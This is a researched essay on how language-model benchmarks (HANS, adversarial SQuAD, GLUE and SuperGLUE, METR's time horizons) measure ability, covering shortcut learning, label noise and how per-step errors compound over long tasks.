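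Training on MultiNLI rarely penalized this shortcut. Of the training pairs it applied to, 2,158 had the label "entailment" and 261 did not, so the shortcut was right 89% of the time.

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to separate the shortcut from real understanding. They wrote 30 templates and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each. The shortcut, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the other half. A system that guessed at random would score about 50% on each half, while one that used the shortcut would score near 100% on the first and near 0% on the second.

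BERT and three older kinds of model, all trained on MultiNLI, were almost always right where the shortcut worked, but in most cases they were right less than 10% of the time where it failed. BERT did better than the others on some constructions, scoring 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% when the two sentences swapped who did what to whom, although its accuracy on MultiNLI was 84%.

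People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI. Ninety-five crowdworkers averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so they were probably not using the same shortcut.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI did not fall. The main problem therefore seems to have been that the original training examples did too little to teach the models to use word order, rather than a limit on what the models could learn.

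Some of this improvement could have come from memorising the templates. When the researchers left certain templates out of the extra training data, BERT handled some of them correctly and failed completely on others. The extra training also improved its results on a separate set of sentences about comparisons, which is some evidence that it had learned more than the templates.

### A misleading sentence in the paragraph

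SQuAD had a similar weakness. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added to each paragraph a sentence that shared words with the question but did not answer it. The answer to one question, about a quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, was John Elway. The added sentence gave the jersey number of an invented quarterback, Jeff Dean, in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A system that had answered correctly without the added sentence answered "Jeff Dean" with it.

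The test had two versions. In the harsher one, the researchers tried several extra sentences on the system and kept the one that lowered its score the most. In the milder one, they picked one at random. The best system in the study had an F1 of 81 on the original questions, 50 on the milder test and 39 on the harsher one.

A system could do well on SQuAD by matching words partly because answering a question took so little of the paragraph. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, found that most SQuAD questions could be answered from a single sentence. In a sample that Miller and colleagues checked by hand, only 8.9% required more than one. A longer paragraph therefore usually added text to search without adding steps of reasoning.

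### Did the improvement carry over?

Miller and colleagues checked whether thousands of attempts at the same test had produced systems that were better only at its particular questions. They ran more than 100 systems from the leaderboard on their new questions about Wikipedia articles, and the average difference from the old scores was only 1.5 points of F1. The newest systems lost no more than the older ones, whereas they should have lost more if years of competition had tuned them to the old test.

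Systems did worse on other kinds of text. Their average F1 fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews, while the researchers' own scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. BERT, for example, scored 92.7 on SQuAD but 80.8 on the Amazon reviews, where people scored 92.1. A system could therefore match people on Wikipedia paragraphs and be well behind them on product reviews of the same length.

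But systems that did better on SQuAD also did better on the other texts. One widely used older system scored 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on the Amazon reviews, far below BERT on both. In general, each extra point on SQuAD went with about one extra point, or slightly more, on each new test set. This is the best evidence that the leaderboard was useful. Its scores overstated how well systems handled unfamiliar text, but they put the systems in roughly the right order.

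Newer systems also became harder to mislead. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, collected later results on Jia and Liang's two tests:

| System | Year | SQuAD | Milder test | Harsher test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT (smaller version) | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet (smaller version) | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

In two years, errors on both tests fell by about half, but they were still more frequent than on the original questions.

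### Overstating and understating progress

Bowman, who had helped build SNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE, thought that researchers often understated what systems could do. Papers cited Jia and Liang's results as if they described current systems, long after better systems had replaced the ones tested. Of ten papers analysing pretrained models, sampled at random from a 2021 conference, none covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. Readers who combined such papers with the latest leaderboard would be comparing the weaknesses of older systems with the scores of newer ones.

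Scores could differ greatly between systems. On SuperGLUE's Winograd sentences, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa scored 96%. Bowman's warning also applies to the experiments with HANS and the misleading sentences. Those experiments show how systems of the late 2010s could earn high scores, but are not evidence that the systems of 2026 have the same weaknesses.

Bowman also objected to a common use of adversarial test sets, which people build by writing items for a system to answer and keeping the ones it gets wrong. This method can give a score of zero to any system that ever makes a mistake, and also to a careful person, at least on tasks where people reasonably disagree about some answers. A low score on such a set shows that the system can fail, but not how often it would fail in ordinary use.

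*Adversarial NLI* (2019) used this method to collect items that were meant to be impossible for a system to solve from the hypothesis alone. In the second of three rounds, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 43.3% after training on the new data, and a version that saw only the hypotheses scored 42.6%, so seeing the premise barely helped. But the same RoBERTa model scored about 86% on MultiNLI, so its score on items chosen to be difficult was a poor estimate of its general ability to compare sentences.

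Others worried more about exaggeration. When DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE, Microsoft said this "marks an important milestone toward general AI". Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argued that no collection of tasks like GLUE or SuperGLUE could support such claims. They compared these benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that supposedly holds everything in the world and has rooms for tall things, small things and carrots.

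Their main objection was to how researchers had chosen the tasks. GLUE and SuperGLUE combined existing datasets that colleagues found interesting, selected partly for practical reasons such as licences and file formats. They argued that a test of general language understanding should start from an account of what understanding involves and then sample its parts. Adding more tasks would not solve the problem, because there would still be no reason to think that the collection represented language use as a whole. The suites also covered only English, and a text-only test could not show whether a system understood the physical or social situation in which people were speaking.

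Raji and colleagues accepted that GLUE could show whether a method worked across the tasks it contained, and they did not want to abolish benchmarks. They wanted researchers to test well-defined abilities and study how systems failed. This is compatible with most of what Bowman wrote, because a researcher can believe that DeBERTa was far better than BERT at resolving pronouns without calling it a milestone toward general AI.

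The disagreement is more about which mistake does greater harm. Raji and colleagues worried that inflated claims would help companies justify using systems where they might fail. Bowman agreed that hype was dangerous, but thought people who saw a system working well would stop listening to researchers who insisted that it understood nothing. He also thought society needed an accurate picture of how capable systems were becoming in order to prepare for their effects.

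### Invalid items and short items

In these arguments, it is easy to confuse an invalid item with one that is too short to reveal much about longer work, but an item can have either fault without the other. An item is invalid if its answer key is wrong, or if a system can get it right without the ability it is supposed to test.

The HANS sentences are as short as any in MultiNLI. "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" take a few seconds to read, but the pair is a good test of whether a system notices who did what to whom, because matching words gives the wrong answer, while linguists almost always answer correctly.

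A task that takes people a long time can still be an invalid test. Suppose a programming job takes a skilled person two days, but someone has left the finished program in a folder the system can open. A system that copies the file will get full marks without showing that it could have done the work.

An item that is a fair test of a person may still be a poor test of a system. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that artifacts do not make any single item incorrect. A person who has never seen SNLI does not know that "sleeping" usually signals a contradiction, so that person has to compare the two sentences. A system that has been trained on half a million labelled pairs can use the word to predict the label without comparing them.

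Researchers can correct the answer key, balance the telltale words across the labels, or add pairs on which word matching fails, but each item will still take a person about 20 seconds. These changes would make a high score better evidence that a system can compare two sentences or find an answer in a paragraph. The score still would not show whether the system could choose which documents to read, or notice on the second day of a task that it had misread one on the first.

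## How did human completion time become a measure of AI ability?

The first people to rate tasks by how long they take a person were mostly trying to forecast AI, not to build benchmarks. The idea appeared in 2016 as a rule of thumb for executives. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, turned it into a measurement. Its researchers timed skilled people on software tasks and worked out how long a task could be before an AI system failed half the time.

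### One second, one minute, one month

In November 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, wrote an article for the *Harvard Business Review* about what AI could and couldn't do. His rule was that if most people can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, companies could probably automate it already or would be able to soon. One of his examples was spotting suspicious behaviour on a security video. He gave no timings, and one of the uses for AI he listed, translating an English sentence into French, takes a professional translator minutes rather than a second. Ng stressed that such systems needed huge numbers of examples, and translators had been producing those for decades.

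Ng's one-second limit covered thought but not reading time, and many people probably know whether a review is favourable by the time they finish reading it. If reading time counted, the limit would exclude almost every item in GLUE, since reading a sentence takes longer than a second.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used a different quantity, the effective horizon length, in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the economy. This length is roughly the amount of data a model has to process before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word of a text has a very short horizon because each prediction can be checked immediately, while a model that runs a company and is trained only on the yearly profit has a very long one. In Cotra's calculation, the computation needed for training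 grows in proportion to this length, so a model with a one-hour horizon needs 3,600 times as much as an otherwise identical model with a one-second horizon.

Cotra's quantity describes how rarely a model gets feedback in training, which can differ greatly from the time a person needs for the same work. A novel might take someone a year to write, but a model that learns from existing novels gets feedback on every word. The quantity was an input to a forecast of costs, and it can't be calculated from a test result.

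Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, came closer to the later measure in a 2023 essay, "Clarifying and predicting AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many competing definitions, and Ngo proposed one that includes a time. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each task. His examples for a one-second AGI included recognising objects in pictures and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The one-minute examples included answering questions about short passages and looking up facts. The one-hour examples included taking an exam and writing a short article, and the one-month examples included writing a large piece of software.

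Two of those examples are the tasks in CoLA and SQuAD. Ngo's one-minute level agrees well with the human times for SQuAD, but his one-second level is too short for CoLA. He meant the levels as illustrations, however, and the definition requires far more than success on one dataset. A system that beat everyone at SQuAD but couldn't look up a fact or blur a face in a photograph would not be a one-minute AGI.

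### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) credit Ngo with the idea of describing AI ability by how long tasks take humans. They replaced "most cognitive tasks" with a fixed set of tasks, and measured how often AI succeeds rather than whether it beats experts. Their measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time humans take to complete tasks on which an AI system has a predicted success rate of 50%.

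The researchers began with 170 automatically scored tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert eight hours. The researchers wrote the remaining 66, which take between one and 30 seconds. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs about 30 times faster takes eight hours.

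People then attempted the tasks in the same computing environment as the AI systems. Most were contractors with about five years' experience in a relevant field. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 of the HCAST tasks.

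A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times are heavily skewed, with a few people taking very long, and because it predicted the AI systems' results better. The RE-Bench tasks were an exception because everyone had eight hours for them. The researchers set their length at eight hours and counted an AI system as successful if it reached the average score of people who had used about that much time.

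Each AI system made about eight attempts at each task. On the longer tasks it could run commands and code, look at what happened and try something else, until it submitted an answer or used up its allowance. Nothing in GLUE or SQuAD had worked like that. The researchers then fitted a curve to each system's successes and failures:

p = σ((log h − log t) × β), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the system's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

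OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of 110 minutes. The length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time is typically about a fifth of its 50% horizon, and with natural logarithms that corresponds to a β of about 0.86. For a task that takes a person eight hours, or 480 minutes, the formula gives

(log 110 − log 480) × 0.86 = −1.27, and p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.27) ≈ 0.22

So o3 should succeed on about 22% of attempts at such tasks. The same calculation gives 80% for a 22-minute task and 98% for a one-minute task.

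Each task in a group of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1 ÷ √n, so 16 versions of a crossword puzzle count as four unrelated tasks.

The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR instead bases difficulty on how long tasks take people, so it can express a system's ability in minutes. This is useful only if human time is related to how hard tasks are for AI systems. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation across tasks in the systems' average success rates.

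METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts results, addresses two common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The system's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

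### Why METR needed tasks of a few seconds

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could not attempt the longer tasks because it could not take in enough text to work with METR's software. Kwa and colleagues gave it zero on all of them, which they thought was fair because GPT-3, a far stronger model, had tried them and scored zero. The shortest of these tasks took a person about a minute, so the results could show only that both models' horizons were below that. They could not be used to measure either horizon or to tell whether GPT-3 was better than GPT-2.

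Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single existing test was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. The 66 short tasks, each a single step of a programmer's working day, filled the lower end of the difficulty range. In these tasks, a person chooses a file, decides which team should look into an alert or what to do with a request, fills in one missing word of code, or does some arithmetic. In one task, the person picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and the answer is credentials.txt.

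LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage from a novel, was already available and had short tasks. Kwa and colleagues decided against it because guessing such words is not directly useful in software engineering. They wanted short tasks that also occur as steps within the longer ones, so that the whole scale would cover one kind of work. They gave the same reason for not using GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren.

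The authors wrote the tasks without seeing how any model did on them, to avoid choosing tasks that suited the models. They started with 71 tasks and dropped those that more than one person had failed.

METR's usual way of timing people adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. For the short tasks, METR timed its own employees using a web page built for the purpose. The recorded time included reading the question and answering it, but not reading the general instructions. Each multiple-choice item used the times of four people, who had one try each. Three people attempted each of the other items, and they could keep trying until they answered correctly or gave up.

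This is much more careful than most timing of 2010s benchmark items, but it relied on a small and unusual group of people. METR's staff know the field well and may recognise a password file faster than the average programmer.

Guessing also complicates measurement at this end of the scale. A program that picks at random from four options is right 25% of the time however hard the question is, but METR's curve assumes that success falls towards zero. This affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Kwa and colleagues found that it made no meaningful difference to their results.

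### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. About six years later, o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, a 3,300-fold increase, or almost 12 doublings. Based on a line through all the leading models, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. If a task set happens to contain ones that are easy for AI, every model's horizon will be higher, but the slope of the trend line will be much the same.

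Progress has been faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's results from early 2026, puts the recent increase at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, METR soon began to run out of tasks that were long enough. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used in the original calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less.

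In January, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others, probably because paying a few people to work for several days on each of dozens of tasks would be expensive, and many of those people would fail.

The larger collection helped for a few weeks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was 12 hours, with an interval from five to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few left with which to find its limit. David Rein, a METR researcher, warned that the measurement was extremely noisy. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted that measurements above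 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week and that the doubling time is still about 3.6 months.

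| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | Lee |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) | Lee |
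| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week | Faisal |

METR's tasks were therefore too short for the best models in the spring of 2026, and the November additions seem to have extended the scale again. The upper end of the scale now depends mostly on estimates of how long people would take. A working month is about two doublings away from a week. Kwa and colleagues, who counted a month as 167 working hours, had expected models to reach it around the middle of 2029 if the long-run trend continued. At the recent pace, models would reach it in the middle of 2027.

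### Is it only about software?

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that people read the results as if they covered everything a person can do in 16 hours. His counterexample is watching a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discussing its plot sensibly.

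METR agrees that the number applies to its own tasks. In later work it measured horizons in other fields and found that they grew exponentially at similar rates but differed greatly in length. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If that is right, a system with a horizon of a week in software might have a horizon of an hour or less in another occupation, and no single figure would describe it.

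The tasks are tidier than most software work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that they are so contrived that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, nobody else is involved, and little changes unless the AI system changes it. Few tasks require the worker to ration a scarce resource or to avoid even a single mistake.

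To find out how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, AI systems did worse on the messier ones. But their results on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates, with no sign that progress on the messy ones had stalled. This is good evidence that the trend isn't limited to tidy tasks, though even the messiest task was scored automatically.

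In the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Neither result has an obvious equivalent in human completion time. On this evidence, a model that could do a week of programming would not succeed half the time at a week of research planning.

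Marcus also objects to a success rate of 50%, because a worker who fails half the time is not much use. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, since even a strong model reliably completes only tasks that are quick for a person. A few broken tasks would also spoil the estimate, because no system could reach 99% if 2% of the tasks had a faulty scoring program.

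### Whose time?

A task doesn't have a single human completion time, because people differ in how much they already know about it. Kwa and colleagues timed the maintainers of one of METR's own software projects on real problems from that project, then gave the same problems to contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long.

One task was to add simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. Another was to fix a program that failed because a folder did not exist, which took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The contractors were capable programmers, but they had to learn how the project worked and sometimes what its tools were.

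The AI systems did worse than their horizons predicted when task length was based on the maintainers' times, but about as well as predicted when it was based on the contractors' times. METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new employee or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project. That reading is reasonable, though the experiment covered only a handful of problems and three models. It also means that an eight-hour horizon might correspond to between half an hour and an hour and a half of an experienced employee's time.

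AI companies' own records are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its AI agents completed research tasks without help. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that the company estimated would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those estimated at four to eight hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, while GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks was about a working week, or 13 to 20 times as long. That difference is close to the largest gaps between contractors and maintainers. Prior knowledge might explain much of it, but OpenAI's tasks were also messier.

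In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a harsher comparison, using an 80% success rate. He calculates that AI reached that rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while estimates based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer. He concludes that such charts badly mislead people about current abilities and how fast they will grow. His conclusion about current abilities is well supported for work inside those two companies. For growth, he has months of data from OpenAI and a single period from Google, compared with METR's six years.

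Completion times can overstate how much work a short task involves. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task might include less than three minutes of the work being measured.

METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which were common on the longer tasks, where 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. If the people who would have needed longest tend to give up, the average time of the rest is too low, and so are the horizons. The researchers were reluctant to count failures because the payment scheme rewarded contractors for abandoning a hard task and starting another. The contractors' own horizon, calculated in the same way as for AI systems, was about an hour and a half, although METR paid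 them for up to eight hours per task.

In late November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the failed attempts included, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The possibility that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best contractors remained untested. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they should, which could also affect the doubling time.

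### Seconds, minutes and the space between

Another objection is that few of the tasks take people between 15 seconds and four minutes. Most of the short tasks take two to 15 seconds, most of the HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, and the systems' success rates differ sharply between the two groups. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this gap limits how well they can measure horizons there. GPT-3.5's horizon of 30 seconds falls in the gap, so it depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

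To check whether the 66 short tasks had produced the trend, they left those tasks out. The longer tasks alone gave a growth rate for 2023 to 2025 about 20% faster than the rate for 2019 to 2025, and that line, extended backwards, agreed with the earlier results. The long-run trend therefore doesn't depend on the short tasks, although the positions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 do.

Doubling a time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. METR's formula assumes that a tenfold increase in human time always adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Moving from three minutes to 30 was therefore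 much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons passed through the two-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the rapid progress of those years may have been easier to achieve than it looked.

Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks, such as one in which experts needed almost 24 hours to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, but he thinks human time is a flawed measure of difficulty. Some tasks that take people a long time are trivial for a computer, and AI systems have struggled with some quick ones. METR requires each task to be a coherent piece of work that people couldn't simply divide among themselves, so a set of short tasks doesn't count as a long one. By this rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, and SQuAD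 is a test of short tasks however many questions it has.

METR's better defence is the strong correlation between human time and AI success. Human time is a useful measure if it rises and falls closely enough with difficulty, even if it isn't what makes a task hard. On METR's tasks it did, except over the flat stretch that Fithian found.

Other researchers measure a task's length in steps. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on AI systems that carry out long tasks. Their survey, *The Horizon Gap*, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions that must follow one another. They treat human time as a way to express what a system can do, and consider it unsettled whether times on a benchmark apply to messier work. By their definition, a SQuAD question has a horizon of about one step, whether its paragraph has 50 words or 500.

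### Where GLUE and SQuAD would fall

METR did not time anyone on GLUE or SQuAD. Kwa and colleagues mention GLUE only as earlier work and say that it mainly tests static knowledge. These benchmarks' positions on METR's scale must therefore be inferred from rough human times that others measured, recommended or implied.

By those times, most of the items take people between 10 and 90 seconds. METR has few tasks in most of that range, so there is little to compare these items with.

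Using human completion times from another source can also distort a trend. METR found this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that came with estimates of how long an engineer would need. Models' time horizons appeared to double about every 70 days on these problems, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. This is probably because the estimates were too low for the easiest problems, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the later improvement too steep. The human times for 2010s benchmark items are even rougher than these estimates.

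A time horizon inferred from human-level performance on a benchmark could be far too long. In 2019, XLNet matched trained people on SQuAD questions that took them roughly half a minute to a minute, which would suggest a time horizon of a minute or more. METR's figure for GPT-2, also released in 2019, is two seconds.

The two results do not conflict, because researchers had fine-tuned XLNet for SQuAD, while GPT-2 was given only a few examples of each kind of task. A time horizon for XLNet would have described its ability on a single task. METR's measure is for general-purpose models tested on a varied set of tasks, and few of the systems at the top of the 2010s leaderboards were general-purpose.

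## Does success on short items predict success on long tasks?

Success on short items partly predicts success on long tasks. General-purpose models that do better on short items usually do better on long tasks too, so short tests are useful for forecasting. But a high score on short items is a poor guide to how long a task a system can finish. A difference in accuracy too small for most tests of the 2010s to detect can mean a tenfold difference in that length, and long tasks also require abilities that short items don't.

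### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the task is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. The system has an even chance of success when this equals one half, which happens at

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

A system with 90% accuracy on each step has an even chance of completing about 7 steps in a row. That number rises to about 69 at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%.

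When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% adds about seven steps, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore give a false impression of slowing progress. Scores rise slowly while the tasks a model can complete keep doubling in length.

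*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers tend to retire a benchmark when scores level off at around 90% to 95%. By the formula above, a model with those scores has an even chance of completing a task of 7 to 14 steps, so researchers stop using the benchmark just when further gains would start to matter most for long tasks.

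### Telling 99% from 99.9%

SuperGLUE's test of Winograd sentences has 146 items. The table shows how systems of different accuracy would do on a test of that size.

| Accuracy per step | Steps with an even chance of success | Average mistakes on 146 items | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 14.6 | almost none |
| 95% | 14 | 7.3 | 0.06% |
| 99% | 69 | 1.5 | 23% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 0.15 | 86% |
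| 99.99% | 6,931 | 0.01 | 99% |

The system with 99.9% accuracy would be less than four times as likely to get a perfect score as the one with 99%. Even after a perfect score, a system's true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 98%, which would give it an even chance of completing only 34 steps without an error.

A larger test solves this part of the problem. On 1,000 items, one system would make about one mistake and the other about ten, and chance would rarely hide that difference. But adding items doesn't fix label noise, which means wrong or disputable answers in the answer key.

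Suppose 2% of the answers in the key to a true-or-false test are wrong. A system that is right 99.9% of the time will score about 97.9%. A system that is right 99% of the time will get about the same score if 1.1% of the key is wrong. Unless someone checks the key, nobody can tell from the score which case they are looking at, even if the test has a million items.

Vendrow and colleagues checked samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and threw out questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or broken. They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of 100% should be possible.

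Researchers removed 86 questions as faulty from a sample of 250 in SQuAD 2.0. One of these asked "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowdworker had apparently made from an ordinary question by changing "is" to "isn't". The models averaged 56.2 errors on the original sample and 9.9 on the cleaned one, so 82% of the models' apparent errors came from the benchmark. The researchers inspected only questions that some model got wrong, so they may have missed other faulty ones.

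The Winograd sentences had far fewer flaws. The researchers removed five of the 200, and the models' average number of errors fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so most of the models' mistakes were real. In one sentence, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee.

The best of these models, all from January 2025 or earlier, made three mistakes on the 195 remaining sentences, an accuracy of 98.5%. At that rate, a model would have an even chance of completing about 45 steps without a mistake. But with so few mistakes, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 15 to 220 steps. A useful estimate would require thousands of carefully checked items, almost all of them easy for the system. Researchers who wanted to show progress had little reason to build such a test.

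### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

The formula also assumes that mistakes occur at random, with the same chance at every step, but some clearly do not. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events in a passage happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time, while other models had no trouble. Such a model can have high average accuracy and still fail at one kind of step almost every time. It would fail a short task that included that step, but might complete a much longer task that did not.

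Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant as a task goes on. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn.

Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A system with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fail that often. The models' accuracy fell as the task went on, and the researchers considered two possible causes, the growing length of the transcript and the models' own earlier mistakes, which might have made further ones more likely.

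To separate the effect of a long transcript from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues edited the transcript to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, whether or not that total was right. Very large models were almost perfect when all the earlier answers were correct, but the models' accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger model size reduced the errors caused by a long transcript, but did not prevent those caused by earlier mistakes.

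Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason through each problem before answering kept a stable accuracy on turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They did not refer back to their old answers while reasoning, which may be why.

In another experiment, models received a long list of words at once and had to give the sum. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If mistakes were independent, GPT-5 would make one in about 9,800 steps and Gemini one in about 540, so their accuracy per step would be 99.99% and 99.8%. Both would usually get a perfect score on a test of 146 single steps, even though GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long.

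Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. It may not even be necessary, because a model that can run code could add up the numbers with a two-line program. The experiment is better evidence about the formula than about real-world work. Accuracy on the first step poorly predicted accuracy on the hundredth, and training a model to reason changed the result more than first-step accuracy would have suggested.

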